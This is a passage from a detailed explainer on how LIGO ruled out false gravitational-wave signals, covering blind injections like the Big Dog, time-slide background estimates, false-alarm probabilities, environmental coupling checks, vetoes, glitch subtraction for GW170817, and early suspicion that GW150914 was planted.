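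The injectors' mistakes did not stop anyone from finding the signal, and the LIGO Scientific Collaboration counts exposing such problems among the purposes of the exercise. Because of the sign error, the signals at the three detectors did not match a wave from the intended direction. The analysts did not notice, because a wave from a different direction could account for the signals. With two strong detectors and one weak one, the model had enough freedom to fit a reversed signal. A real calibration error of the same kind could therefore have led to a confident but wrong position on the sky, and only the injectors' record would have exposed it.

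### What the exercises tested

An injection that everyone knows about can show that the software finds a signal. It can't test how people decide what to do about one, because they already know it is a test and have nothing at stake. The Big Dog, the secret signal of 2010, required nine people to decide in the middle of the night whether to involve astronomers, and hundreds to agree on what they would say in public and how sure they were.

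The Big Dog was also the first realistic test of the software that estimates a source's properties. *Big Dig* (2013), a note by the co-chair of the group that reviewed those estimates, recalls that much of the work lay in tracking down possible errors and deciding which statements about the source the data could support. The note credits the exercise with leading to two shared libraries, one of analysis code and one of waveform models. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) later used this code to study the Big Dog alongside other hardware and software injections. It explored the possible values of the source properties with two independent methods, and the results agreed well.

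The more lasting result was an agreement about what evidence the collaboration would accept as a detection. It still had no such agreement after the Equinox Event, but it had settled the question by vote by the time the Big Dog was over, and it had a checklist and a committee that it could use again in 2015. In Kanner and Weinstein's account, this was the exercise's main achievement.

But the injectors imitated only gravitational waves, never a glitch that happened to affect both sites, so nobody learned whether the collaboration would reject a convincing false signal. The Equinox Event showed that analysts could hold back when the statistics were weak, but not what they would do if the statistics were strong and the cause was an unknown fault in the detectors.

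### Objections to the practice

The secrecy depended on trust. The published accounts mention no technical barrier that would have stopped someone with access to the forbidden channels from looking. One person who looked and told a few friends could have saved them months of work, or ruined the exercise without anyone noticing. Hundreds of people kept working until the envelope was opened, which makes a widespread leak unlikely but doesn't rule out a private one. Trust would be a weak safeguard where people have more to gain from knowing the answer.

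Blind injections also took a great deal of effort and may have made people less willing to believe a real signal. In his slides *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, Weinstein (2017) jokes about choosing between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and going to bed because the event is probably a fake. He and Kanner describe in Nautilus swinging between excitement and exhaustion for months without knowing whether the signal was fake.

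The sceptics also had good reason to bet that a loud chirp in 2010 was an injection, because real detections were expected to be rare. If a search finds nothing, the usual 90% upper limit is the merger rate that would have produced 2.3 detections on average. Abadie and colleagues' limit for pairs of neutron stars was about 130 times the realistic estimate of how often they merge, and for mergers involving black holes the ratio was 1,000 or more. So all the LIGO and Virgo data up to then should have contained only about 0.02 detectable mergers. The estimates could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten, but even ten times as many mergers would have raised that number only to about 0.2.

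Weinstein and Kanner reply that the doubt was useful. A scientist who thought the detectors too insensitive to see anything had to admit that a signal might turn up, and one who hoped for a discovery had to consider that it might be fake, so both had to look at the evidence. This is plausible, and the Big Dog did get a thorough investigation. But the claim rests on the testimony of two participants, and nobody ran the same analysis with a group that had been told there would be no injections. The argument also works better for enthusiasts than for sceptics, because a sceptic who can attribute a signal to the injectors has less need to change his mind about the detectors.

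A third complaint is that there were too few trials to estimate how often a search succeeds. The Big Dog was the only simulated merger that the injectors added during that run, and the analysts found it, but even a search that found only 5% of signals would do as well one time in 20. Software injections already measured how often searches succeed, however, so the blind injections weren't needed for that. The real weakness is that only the blind injections tested whether several hundred people would reach the right conclusion, and three signals are too few to show how reliably they do.

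Some searches for dark matter get around this by using many easy-to-make fakes. LUX-ZEPLIN, an experiment in South Dakota, watches a large tank of liquid xenon for the tiny flashes that a dark-matter particle might cause if it struck an atom. Its software secretly adds fake events, called salt, which physicists build from calibration data. The analysts find out which events were salt only after they have fixed their rules for selecting real ones. This guards against adjusting the rules after seeing a promising event, and there can be enough salt to check what fraction of it the rules accept.

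Salt never passes through the detector, so it resembles LIGO's software injections more than its hardware ones. It also creates less work for researchers. A dark-matter search typically looks for a small excess of events over a known background, so no single salt event leads a collaboration to spend six months on a discovery paper.

### The end of blind injections

Biwer and colleagues wrote in December 2016 that LIGO had made no blind injections in O1 and planned none for later runs. None seems to have taken place since. The plan may have changed fairly late. Weinstein writes in his slides that nobody convened an injection team for Advanced LIGO, but he and Kanner write in Nautilus that a team might have been active if the first detection had come a few days later, after the observing run officially began.

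Biwer and colleagues do not explain the decision, but the odds that favoured the sceptics in 2010 had reversed. Abadie and colleagues expected the advanced detectors to observe tens of mergers a year. When real signals arrive that often, a collaboration can practise on them, and a fake mainly takes time away from analysing them.

The alerts are another likely reason. In 2010 LIGO and Virgo sent alerts to a small group of partners, who pointed their telescopes at an empty patch of sky. Since 2019 the collaborations have issued alerts publicly, often within minutes. A secret injection would now mislead astronomers around the world who had never agreed to take part, unless someone held back the alert, in which case the analysts would know the signal was fake.

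## How is the chance of a false coincidence calculated?

Analysts estimated that noise would produce a candidate like the Big Dog once in 7,000 years, but they had only about half a year of data. To make such an estimate, physicists need to know how often glitches at separate sites line up by accident, a rate they call the background.

In many experiments, people can measure the background by removing the source. To find out how often a Geiger counter clicks on its own, for example, they can move the radioactive sample to another room. *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) explains that LIGO can't do this because nothing shields a detector from gravitational waves, so no stretch of data is certain to contain only noise. Theory doesn't help either, because glitches have many causes and nobody can predict how often the loud ones will occur. Physicists therefore have to estimate the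 background from the same data they are searching.

### Time slides

They do this by deliberately misaligning the data. If physicists add five seconds to every time recorded at Livingston, the two halves of a real signal no longer line up, and any coincidences they find are accidents. Weber did something similar when he delayed the signal from one of his bars. Modern searches repeat it with a great many delays:

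1. Search each detector's data separately and list the triggers.
2. Shift all the triggers from one detector by a fixed amount, longer than a wave could take to travel between the sites.
3. Look for coincidences under the same rules as in the real search, and rank them.
4. Repeat with twice the shift, three times the shift and so on, and pool the results.
5. Count how many of these accidental coincidences rank at least as high as the candidate.

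Each repetition is called a time slide. In the search that assessed GW150914, two triggers counted as coincident if they came within 15 milliseconds of each other, which allowed 10 milliseconds for travel between the detectors and 5 for timing errors. The shifts were multiples of 0.1 seconds.

A slide produces about as much artificial observing time as the real search covered. If that time is T and the shifts are multiples of δ, there are about T/δ possible slides, so the total background time is

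$$T_b=\frac{T^2}{\delta}$$

as *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) sets out. With 16 days of data and shifts of 0.1 seconds, this gives about 14 million slides and 600,000 years.

Those years contain less information than the same number of years of new data would, because every slide rearranges the same triggers. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that adding slides eventually stops making the estimate more precise. In *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance*, Capano, Dent and colleagues (2016) give a rule of thumb for the error that remains. The relative error is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of triggers in a single detector that are loud enough to matter, regardless of how many coincidences the slides make out of them. If a hundred thousand accidental coincidences all involve the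 same four Hanford glitches, the uncertainty is still about 50%.

### Ranking the coincidences

To count the accidents that look at least as good as the candidate, physicists need one number that says how good a coincidence looks. Loud glitches make SNR alone a poor choice, so the search also tests the shape. It divides the predicted waveform into p frequency bands, chosen so that each should supply an equal share of the SNR, and computes

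$$\chi_r^2=\frac{p}{2p-2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left|\rho_i-\frac{\rho}{p}\right|^2$$

where ρ is the SNR and ρᵢ is the part of it that came from band i. For a real signal in well-behaved noise, this is close to 1. If it is larger than 1, the search reduces the SNR to

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\rho}{\left[(1+(\chi_r^2)^3)/2\right]^{1/6}}$$

Suppose a glitch has an SNR of 20, all of it from one of 16 bands. Then χᵣ² is 200 and the re-weighted SNR is 1.6, too low for the search to keep the trigger. A merger signal with the same SNR, spread over the bands as predicted, has a re-weighted SNR of about 20.

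The ranking statistic for a coincidence is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two detectors' re-weighted SNRs. According to *Prospects for Observing and Localizing Gravitational-Wave Transients*, each one-unit increase in this statistic made false coincidences about 100 times rarer in the data of 2009 and 2010.

The shape test works less well on heavy binaries. Their signals last only a few cycles in the detector's sensitive range, so there is less shape to check and more glitches pass the test. A search therefore sorts its waveforms into classes and compares each candidate only with false coincidences from the same class.

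### From a count to a probability

The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the number of accidental coincidences that rank at least as high as the candidate, divided by the background time. The false-alarm probability is the chance that noise would produce at least one of them during the real search. If accidents occur at random and independently, the chance of none in an observing time T is exp(−T × FAR), so the false-alarm probability is

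$$F=1-e^{-T\times \mathrm{FAR}}$$

This formula gives the 11% for the Equinox Event. When the result is small, it is almost equal to T × FAR.

If no accident ranks as high as the candidate, the count is zero, but this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The PyCBC pipeline, which made the main estimate for GW150914, therefore adds one to the count. If the candidate is noise, it is another draw from the same pool as the accidents and is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking, so the chance that it comes first is one in the size of the pool.

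A search that compares candidates only within classes must also account for the number of classes. If each of six classes produces a false coincidence of a given rarity once in 40,000 years, then one occurs in any of the six about six times as often. Physicists therefore multiply the rate by the number of classes, which they call a trials factor.

A false-alarm probability of 2% means that noise alone would produce a candidate at least this strong in 2% of such searches. The probability that this particular candidate is noise may differ, because it also depends on how common real signals are.

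### The Big Dog in numbers

The Big Dog had a ranking statistic of 12.5. Abadie and colleagues first ran 100 time slides, and no accidental coincidence of the same class ranked as high. But 100 slides gave too little background time to show more than that such coincidences happen less than once in 23 years.

They then took four months of data around the event and ran every possible slide in steps of five seconds. This gave 200,000 years of background, with five accidents that ranked at least as high as the candidate, or one per 40,000 years. The search had three classes by chirp mass and, at the time of the event, two by which detectors took part, so the trials factor was 6. That brings the rate to about one in 6,700 years, which they rounded to 7,000. Over the 0.47 years of data they had searched, the false-alarm probability was

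$$1-e^{-0.47/7000}\approx 7\times10^{-5}$$

or about one in 15,000.

Physicists often express such a probability as a number of standard deviations (σ), the distance from the center of a bell curve beyond which the remaining tail has that probability. Particle physicists usually require 5σ, about one in 3.5 million, before they claim a discovery. The Big Dog's probability corresponds to about 3.8σ.

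### Should a candidate count towards its own background?

In all five of those accidents, a slide had paired the Big Dog's own trigger at Hanford with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. When the analysts removed eight seconds of data around the event and repeated the slides, no accident ranked as high as the Big Dog.

The decision made a large difference to the result. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, extrapolates from the background without the candidate and gets a rate about 100 times lower, or one in several hundred thousand years, but stresses that this is only suggestive. *Analysis Framework for the Prompt Discovery of Compact Binary Mergers* (2016) later applied a second pipeline, GstLAL, which estimates the background from triggers that have no partner at the other site and so leaves the candidate out. It found a rate of one in about 2.7 million years. (GstLAL also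 ranks coincidences differently, so removing the candidate needn't account for the whole difference.)

By Capano and colleagues' rule of thumb, even the higher figure had a relative error of about 100%, because all five events counted depended on a single Hanford trigger. If they had been independent, the error would have been about 45%.

The argument for removing the candidate is that a real signal isn't noise. If the Big Dog had been a gravitational wave, its Hanford trigger would not have been evidence of how often Hanford glitches. Keeping the candidate makes a real signal look less significant than it is, especially if the signal is loud. It also makes weaker candidates in the same data look less significant, because physicists compare them with chance coincidences that the strong signal helped to create.

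The argument for keeping the Hanford trigger is that the calculation is meant to estimate how often a candidate like this would appear if all the triggers were noise. Under that assumption, the trigger is a glitch, and it is the best available evidence that Hanford produces glitches that loud. Deleting it would mean assuming that the candidate is real.

Capano and colleagues tested both choices on simulated data. They invented 14 combinations of noise and signals, generated 100,000 observing runs for each, and had three teams estimate the false-alarm probability of the highest-ranked coincidence in every run. The teams didn't know how the data had been made, but the organisers did and could calculate the true probability.

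Each run had about 10,000 triggers per detector and about ten accidental coincidences. So the loudest glitch at a given detector coincided by chance with a trigger at another detector in about one run in a thousand. When that happens, an analyst who keeps all the triggers sees that the glitch would also have made a high-ranking coincidence with many other triggers. An analyst who removes the glitch sees only the quieter ones, and concludes that the coincidence was extremely rare.

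In runs with only noise, the teams that kept all the triggers reported a probability of one in 10,000 or less about as often as they should have. When they removed the coincident triggers, they reported such a probability about three times too often, and seven times too often with noise modelled on real detectors. The three teams used different algorithms, but this had little effect on the results.

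Removal's one advantage was that its estimates, averaged over many runs, were about right unless signals were common. Estimates that kept everything were too high on average, often by a factor of two or more. But the average with removal was about right because a few large overestimates balanced many underestimates. An analyst using removal with one observing run and one candidate would most likely get a figure that was too low.

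Keeping all the triggers also separated signals from noise slightly better when signals were rare. When most runs contained a signal, the two choices did equally well. Neither could handle a signal that was very loud in one detector and too weak to register in the other. Such a signal never forms a coincidence, so removing coincidences leaves it in the background.

Capano and colleagues recommended keeping the candidate for the first detections. Their simulation used a single waveform, whereas a real search uses many thousands, so they expect the probability at which removal starts to mislead to be much lower in practice. Their recommendation still seems right for a field that had yet to make a detection. Removing the candidate can make an accident look like a discovery, and after Weber that mistake would have done far more harm than doubting a real signal, which can happen when the candidate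 is kept.

### GW150914

For GW150914, Abbott and colleagues included the candidate in the data they used to estimate its background. They also chose the search settings using data from before September 12, 2015, and stopped adjusting them once they knew of the event, so they avoided the suspicion Weber had faced over his threshold.

Its re-weighted SNRs were 19.5 at Hanford and 13.3 at Livingston, which combine to 23.6. The slides gave 608,000 years of background, and no accident ranked as high. With three classes of waveform, the false-alarm rate was below one in 203,000 years. The search covered 16 days, or 0.044 years, so the false-alarm probability was below

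$$\frac{0.044}{203{,}000}\approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

or about one in five million. This works out at roughly 5.05σ, which the paper gives as 5.1σ.

GW150914 had no equivalent of the five chance coincidences that had complicated the Big Dog. The slides paired each half of GW150914 with noise from the other site, and these pairs form a tail in the background. But each half was the highest-ranked trigger in its own detector, so a slide could only pair it with something weaker than its true partner, and no slide could have produced a higher-ranked coincidence. The figure of 203,000 years therefore reflects how much data the physicists had, and would have been the same for a louder signal.

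More data should lower the limit. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) repeated the calculation with about three times as much observing time and put the rate below 6×10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 1.7 million years. This is about eight times lower than the earlier limit, close to the factor of nine that the formula for background time predicts.

GstLAL can estimate smaller probabilities because it doesn't use slides. It measures how often each detector produces triggers with a given SNR and quality of fit, then multiplies the two probabilities, as for two independent dice. It gave GW150914 a false-alarm probability of 1.4×10⁻¹¹, even with the candidate's own triggers included in the estimate. But that figure relied on pooling the waveforms into 248 groups of about 1,000 and assuming that noise was equally likely to trigger any waveform in a group. Without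 that assumption, the smallest probability the method could support was about 10⁻⁸. Abbott and colleagues chose to announce the weaker PyCBC limit.

Once the LIGO and Virgo collaborations accepted GW150914 as real, they removed it from the background before assessing other candidates. The next candidate, LVT151012, had a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. The PyCBC search gave it a false-alarm rate of one per 2.3 years and a false-alarm probability of 2%, while GstLAL gave one per 1.1 years and 5%. The collaborations did not claim it as a detection.

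### What time slides cannot measure

Time slides measure how often independent glitches coincide by chance. If something disturbed both sites at once, its two triggers would line up in the real data, but the shift would separate them just as it separates the two triggers from a gravitational wave. The disturbance would therefore be missing from the background and could look like a highly significant signal. Taking more slides wouldn't help. Abbott and colleagues tested whether different slides gave independent counts and found that they did, but this doesn't show that the noise at the two sites is independent, which physicists have to establish by other means.

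The method also needs at least two detectors, and sometimes only one is running. With no second list of triggers to shift, physicists can only compare a trigger with others from the same detector. If Hanford had been alone in September 2015, its trigger from GW150914 would still have been the highest-ranked in 16 days of data. But physicists could have concluded from counting only that noise produced a trigger ranked that high less than about once in 16 days, compared with once in 203,000 years for the pair. To claim a lower rate, they would have to fit a curve to the recorded noise and extend it to triggers louder than any in that noise, and there may be no data to check the extension.

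Current pipelines still assign false-alarm rates to single-detector candidates, relying heavily on the shape test. *A hybrid log-likelihood-ratio statistic for single-detector SPIIR gravitational-wave searches* (2026) describes a way to do this in SPIIR, another LIGO search pipeline, using a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how probable a trigger's properties would be for a signal with how probable they would be for noise. In a test on Livingston data with simulated mergers of a neutron star and a black hole, the simulations SPIIR recovered had high SNRs and fitted their waveforms well. SPIIR missed six that were close enough to Earth that they should have stood out, because their SNR and fit were closer to those of the detector's ordinary noise.

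## How are disturbances on Earth ruled out?

A lightning strike or a power surge can affect both sites at once and imitate a gravitational wave, and time slides can't show how often this happens. To rule out such causes, physicists record what is happening around each detector and measure how strongly each kind of disturbance affects the strain. They can then calculate whether anything they recorded was large enough to produce a candidate. They also use these records to find and discard noisy data.

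### The sensors

Seismometers at each LIGO site measure slow ground motion, and accelerometers measure the faster vibration of floors, vacuum chambers and optical tables. The sites also have microphones, magnetometers, radio receivers, weather stations and mains voltage monitors. Hanford has a cosmic-ray detector under one of its mirrors. *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal GW150914* (Abbott et al., 2016) reports 173 environmental channels at Hanford and 130 at Livingston. They are among more than 200,000 auxiliary channels at each detector, most of which record the state of the instrument itself, such as the angle of a mirror or the control signal that holds it in place.

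Physicists choose environmental sensors that are much more sensitive to disturbances than the interferometer is. Vibration from a passing truck should therefore be obvious in the accelerometers even when it is far too weak to affect the measured strain.

### Making noise on purpose

To find out how much a disturbance matters, physicists create one. They play sound through loudspeakers, shake the equipment with mechanical shakers and produce magnetic fields with coils of wire up to five metres across. They then compare the readings with those from a quiet period. Nguyen, Schofield and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Noise in Advanced LIGO Detectors*, give the coupling at each frequency as

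$$CF(f)=\sqrt{\frac{Y_{\rm inj}^2-Y_{\rm bkg}^2}{X_{\rm inj}^2-X_{\rm bkg}^2}}$$

where X is the sensor reading and Y the detector's output, with the artificial disturbance (inj) and without it (bkg). Suppose a loudspeaker makes a sensor reading ten times larger and doubles the noise in the detector's output. If both quiet levels are 1, the coupling is √(3/99), or about 0.17. Ordinary sound at that frequency then contributes about 0.17 to an output noise of 1. If the output doesn't change, physicists can only put an upper limit on the coupling.

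The result is uncertain because the sensor is rarely exactly where the disturbance enters the detector. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the source, the measured couplings typically varied by a factor of 1.4 for vibration and 1.7 for magnetic fields. They also tested the method on real disturbances. During a loud thunderstorm at Livingston, predictions from accelerometer readings matched the size of several bursts in the detector's output to within a factor of two. Predictions for passing helicopters were about as good in most cases.

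The formula also assumes that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect without changing the frequency. Scattered light violates this assumption. When stray light bounces off a vibrating surface and rejoins the main beam, slow motion of the surface can cause noise at higher frequencies. Physicists look for such effects by repeating a test at different strengths, and by playing a single tone and checking for a response at other frequencies.

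Tests like these predate Advanced LIGO. *Environmental Influences on the LIGO Gravitational Wave Detectors during the 6th Science Run* (2014) describes tests with a one-metre coil and concludes that low-frequency magnetic fields had little effect on sensitivity, apart from the 60 Hz field from the mains supply. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* reports that Virgo had automated its magnetic and acoustic tests by O4.

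The sensors can also be miscalibrated. Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) report in *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* that in 2025 LIGO recalibrated the magnetometers buried outside its buildings. The new calibration factors were about 20% lower than the old ones at Hanford and 70 to 75% lower at Livingston. Glanzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier calibration, in which the reference magnetometer was not fully isolated from the one being tested.

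### The checks on GW150914

Abbott and colleagues checked the data from every environmental sensor for the second around GW150914 and followed up any sensor that showed more power in the signal's frequency range than ordinary noise should produce in 1,000 seconds. They also inspected plots of every auxiliary channel by eye. A few channels showed a disturbance within a second of the signal, so they used the measured couplings to calculate how much each disturbance could have affected the strain.

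| Disturbance | How many times too weak to produce GW150914 |
|---|---|
| Magnetic fields from lightning | at least 1,000 |
| Excess in two Livingston magnetometers that would respond to a global disturbance | at least 40 |
| Ground vibration at Hanford, probably from an air compressor about 100 m from the optics | at least 30 |
| Magnetic fields in electronics rooms | at least 20 |
| Vibration recorded by a seismometer and three accelerometers | at least 17 |

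About 60 lightning strikes occurred around the world during that second, including a very powerful one over Burkina Faso. Lightning is so common that any candidate will coincide with some strikes. Physicists need the couplings because the coincidence alone isn't evidence that lightning caused the signal.

The argument doesn't depend on knowing the couplings precisely. Even if a prediction were wrong by a factor of two, a disturbance 17 times too weak would still be more than eight times too weak. A disturbance large enough to imitate the signal would have been unmistakable in the sensors. None of the disturbances matched the signal's timing and frequency either.

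This is convincing for disturbances that enter from outside, but a fault inside the instrument may leave no trace in any auxiliary channel. Blips, glitches lasting only a few cycles, are a known example. They occur at both LIGO sites, and nobody has found their cause. Abbott and colleagues note that blips had never been seen at both sites at the same time, and that they lack GW150914's many cycles and rising frequency. Time slides also account for the chance that two unrelated blips coincide. This leaves the possibility of an unknown fault that affects both detectors together and that no sensor records.

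### Tracing glitches to their causes

Physicists classify glitches by their shape on a spectrogram, a plot of how the power at each frequency changes over time. A program called Omicron finds the bursts of power, and a citizen-science project called Gravity Spy helps sort them. One type, called a blip, looks like a teardrop. Scattered light produces glitches at low frequencies, usually below 40 Hz.

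Scattered light was the main problem at Livingston in O4. *Analysis of LIGO glitches during the first part of the fourth LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA observing run* (2025) reports about 31 glitches an hour with a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, compared with 26 in O3. LIGO had reduced scattered light between the runs, but glitches at the lowest frequencies became more common.

Glanzer and colleagues describe two groups of these glitches that needed different repairs. The louder ones followed slow ground motion and became much rarer in 2025, after LIGO installed screens in front of Livingston's mirrors to block light scattered near the edges. The weaker ones came from the motion of an optical table in one vacuum chamber. After LIGO actively isolated the table from the ground, the same ground motion no longer produced them.

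Hanford's glitch rate in the last part of O4 was the lowest recorded by any advanced detector. Blips there had fallen from 1.68 an hour in O3 to 0.84 after a change to the feedback controls, but the cause of blips is still unknown.

Some noise is continuous. Hanford's data contained a series of narrow peaks about 30 Hz apart, which magnetometers helped trace to video cameras near the main laser. The peaks disappeared when staff switched the cameras off. Livingston uses different cameras and keeps them off while observing, and its data don't have these peaks.

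Physicists had less success with a problem at Livingston, where the detector's sensitivity sometimes rises and falls about every half hour. Temperature, humidity and several electronic signals follow the same cycle, and a statistical analysis picked out different channels on different days. When so many channels vary together, correlation can't show which of them is the cause. Switching off a suspected source can identify the cause, as it did with the cameras, but the experiments tried at Livingston have not yet found it.

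### Vetoes

If physicists can't remove the source of some noise, they can remove the affected data. For the search that found GW150914, they sorted vetoes into three categories:

- Category 1 covers a known, serious fault, such as a key component not working normally. No search analyses these data.
- Category 2 covers periods when a known source of noise is active and physicists understand how it reaches the strain. Each search applies only the vetoes that improve its own results.
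- Category 3 is mainly for statistical correlations, in which glitches in the strain tend to accompany activity in an auxiliary channel but nobody understands why.

A veto can discard real signals along with glitches, because signals arrive in noisy periods as often as in quiet ones. If it removes 3% of the observing time, it loses about 3% of the signals. Physicists therefore compare the fraction of glitches removed with the fraction of time lost. The two would be about equal if the vetoed periods were unrelated to glitches.

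The most important veto in the GW150914 analysis dealt with a fault in the electronics that modulated Hanford's laser light at 45 MHz. In 11 days of data, it removed 56% of the glitches with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 while discarding 3% of the time, which is about 19 times the share of glitches expected by chance. Over the whole analysis period, category 1 vetoes at Hanford removed 4.6% of the time when both detectors were running, and those at Livingston removed 0.07%.

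The vetoes matter most for weak candidates. Without them, LVT151012's false-alarm probability would have been 14% instead of 2%. They made no significant difference to GW150914, which was louder than every background event with or without them.

By O4, searches for mergers were discarding much less data. Category 1 removed less than about 0.1% of each LIGO detector's data, and these searches had largely stopped using category 2. The PyCBC pipeline instead uses iDQ, a program that estimates from the auxiliary channels how likely a glitch is at each moment. In real time, PyCBC rejects any candidate within a second of a confidently identified glitch. In the later, more careful search, it lowers the candidate's rank instead, and lowers it further if glitches often resemble that type of waveform. In two weeks of Hanford data, the periods iDQ flagged made up only 0.08% of the time but contained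 nearly 14% of the triggers from the shortest waveforms.

This method can keep a strong signal that arrives when the data are noisy, whereas in 2007 an earthquake veto removed a simulated inspiral. Many searches for short bursts of any shape still use category 2 vetoes because they have no predicted waveform to help them recognise a glitch.

### Channels that respond to real signals

The control system reacts to gravitational waves, so some auxiliary channels respond to real signals. A veto based on one of these channels could remove a real signal from the data.

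Physicists find these channels by making many hardware injections and checking whether each channel responds more often than chance would explain. If it does, they call the channel unsafe and don't use it for vetoes. Glanzer and colleagues tested about 5,000 channels this way, repeated the tests during the second part of O4, and found no significant changes in which channels were safe. The injected signals were short pulses, so the tests are weaker evidence of how a channel would respond to a very different kind of signal.

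### The glitch that overlapped GW170817

Sometimes a glitch overlaps a gravitational-wave signal. GW170817, detected on August 17, 2017, was the first signal from two merging neutron stars. About 1.1 seconds before the merger, a glitch at Livingston briefly exceeded the range of the electronics that control a mirror. Such glitches happen every few hours at each LIGO detector, and their cause is unknown. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, explain that the glitch stopped the automatic searches from registering the signal at Livingston. The signal was stronger there than at Hanford, and physicists found it by looking at the data themselves.

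Astronomers needed to know quickly where to point their telescopes, so the team first cut out 0.2 seconds of Livingston data and smoothed the edges of the gap. This also removed part of the signal. When Pankow and colleagues did the same to a simulated signal, its SNR at Livingston fell by about 7% and the source seemed slightly farther away than it was.

Over the following days, the team used the program BayesWave to subtract the glitch and keep the signal. BayesWave describes the data as a sum of wavelets, short oscillations that grow and fade, each specified by five numbers. A gravitational wave reaches both detectors, so one set of wavelets can describe it at both, with four more numbers for properties such as its direction. Noise differs between the sites, so each detector needs its own set. If each set has ten wavelets, the shared description takes 54 numbers and the separate one takes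 100. If both fit equally well, the simpler one is preferable, so the program can attribute the shared part to the wave and subtract the rest.

No glitch-free version of Livingston's GW170817 recording exists, so Pankow and colleagues tested the subtraction method on four simulated signals, which they added to Livingston data near similar glitches. One signal represented neutron stars of 1.68 and 1.13 solar masses. With the glitch left in, the analysis estimated 39 and 5.8 solar masses, with very small uncertainties. After they subtracted the glitch, the estimates were 1.62 and 1.17, and the true values were well within the uncertainties.

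In two other tests the stars had nearly equal masses, and the true values fell just outside the 90% ranges. This also happened in an analysis without noise, so the subtraction did not cause it.

GW170817 was a favourable case because the signal lasted over a minute and the glitch only a few milliseconds. Signals from heavy black holes are much shorter, so they are harder to separate from a glitch.

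### Choosing a veto after seeing the candidate

All these choices can change how significant a candidate looks. Physicists who already know about a candidate they like may be tempted to veto the period containing the strongest background event it is compared with. They could also find an excuse to reject a candidate they dislike. For example, if each of 5,000 channels has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a disturbance in any given second, about five will show one during any candidate, real or not.

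The requirements for a category 2 veto reduce this risk. Physicists must understand how the noise reaches the strain and show that the veto is safe and improves the background of the search as a whole. None of these requirements depends on a particular candidate. Measured couplings help similarly, because a disturbance counts against a candidate only if it was strong enough to affect the strain noticeably.

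After GW150914, the team also avoided changing the detectors' configuration for about six weeks, until it had 16 days of usable data from both. If the configuration had changed, the background estimated from those data might not have applied to the detectors as they were when they recorded the signal.

But the team must have chosen the threshold for the 45 MHz veto after GW150914 arrived, because they based it on 11 days of data from an analysis period that began only two days before the signal. GW150914 didn't need the vetoes, so this doesn't weaken the case for it. It would matter more for a claim based on LVT151012, because the vetoes cut that candidate's false-alarm probability by a factor of seven.

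In O4, LIGO ran a standard set of automatic tests on every candidate. For the second part of the run, it gave each test its own threshold, based on how often that test had raised true and false alarms in the first part. If a test found a problem, the team on duty investigated within minutes, and volunteers reviewed every candidate again later.

LIGO also adopted a stricter rule for subtracting glitches. It had subtracted them for 25 candidates in the second part of O4, but studies showed that many glitches near a signal don't affect the estimates of its source. In the third part, it subtracted glitches that overlapped the signal in both time and frequency, and left others alone if their SNR was below 50. Even with fixed thresholds, some decisions required judgment. For example, when LIGO and its partners withdrew an alert because of noise, they considered both the search software's performance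 and the condition of the data.

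## Could the first detection have been planted?

Many of the scientists who first saw GW150914 assumed that a colleague had added it as a test. Environmental sensors can't rule this out, because someone can push a mirror on purpose without disturbing anything around the detector. LIGO's staff spent the following weeks looking for signs of an injection, whether authorised, accidental or malicious. They excluded most possibilities by measurement, but rejected a few only because carrying them out would have been so hard.

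### First reactions

Marco Drago, a postdoctoral researcher in Hanover, was the first to see the automatic alert. Zee News reports that he took the signal for an injection because it was so strong. Rainer Weiss, who had proposed LIGO in 1972, also first thought it was fake, as he recalls in TED's *How to catch a ripple in spacetime* (2016).

It was sensible to suspect that the signal had been planted. LIGO regularly added fake signals to test its searches, and nobody had ever seen a real one. The signal also arrived during a test run, a few days before O1 officially began. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2018), which reprints The New Yorker's account of the discovery, describes two people at Livingston who had been shaking equipment and switching on magnetic fields until about 4 a.m., less than an hour before the signal.

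Michael Landry, who led the vetting of candidates, knew how convincing a fake could be because he had inserted the fake signal called the Big Dog himself, according to *Ten years later, Eastern Washington scientist reflects on LIGO discovery* (Sowa, 2025). LIGO's rules didn't let him ask whether anyone had made an injection, only whether LIGO was in a period for blind injections, and it was not. The four members of the blind-injection team also denied involvement, though Drago wondered whether the denials were part of the test. One of the four, LIGO executive director David Reitze, worried that someone else had planted the signal maliciously.

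Quanta Magazine's *Gravitational Waves Discovered at Long Last* (2016) reports that the signal looked so much like a textbook example that many people suspected hacking. In *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, the LIGO physicist Matthew Evans (2015) argues that a signal that fitted general relativity badly would have been more suspicious, because the theory has a better record than hardware injections. The Big Dog injection supports this argument, since its injectors used an outdated waveform and reversed the sign at one detector, but the argument is weaker against a more careful fake.

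In a review of Collins's book *Gravity's Kiss*, Foust writes that people inside the collaboration had little doubt about the signal once they had ruled out a blind injection. LIGO investigated the other possibilities anyway.

### Five explanations

Evans, in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, a technical note for colleagues, lists the explanations that remained:

1. A gravitational wave.
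2. An outside disturbance that affected both observatories at once.
3. A hardware fault at both sites, or deliberate interference with the hardware.
4. A "rogue injection", which is a signal that a person or a software bug added to the digital control system in some non-standard way.
5. Altered data files, with the signal added after the data had left the control system.

The list omits ordinary and blind injections because LIGO had immediately searched the records that both kinds leave and found nothing. LIGO also wasn't ready to make injections. Nobody at Livingston had yet calculated the filters that convert a desired strain into the right push on a mirror.

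Abbott and colleagues used measured couplings to exclude lightning and vibration, which addresses the second explanation. Evans wrote his note to test the fourth explanation.

### Following the signal through the control system

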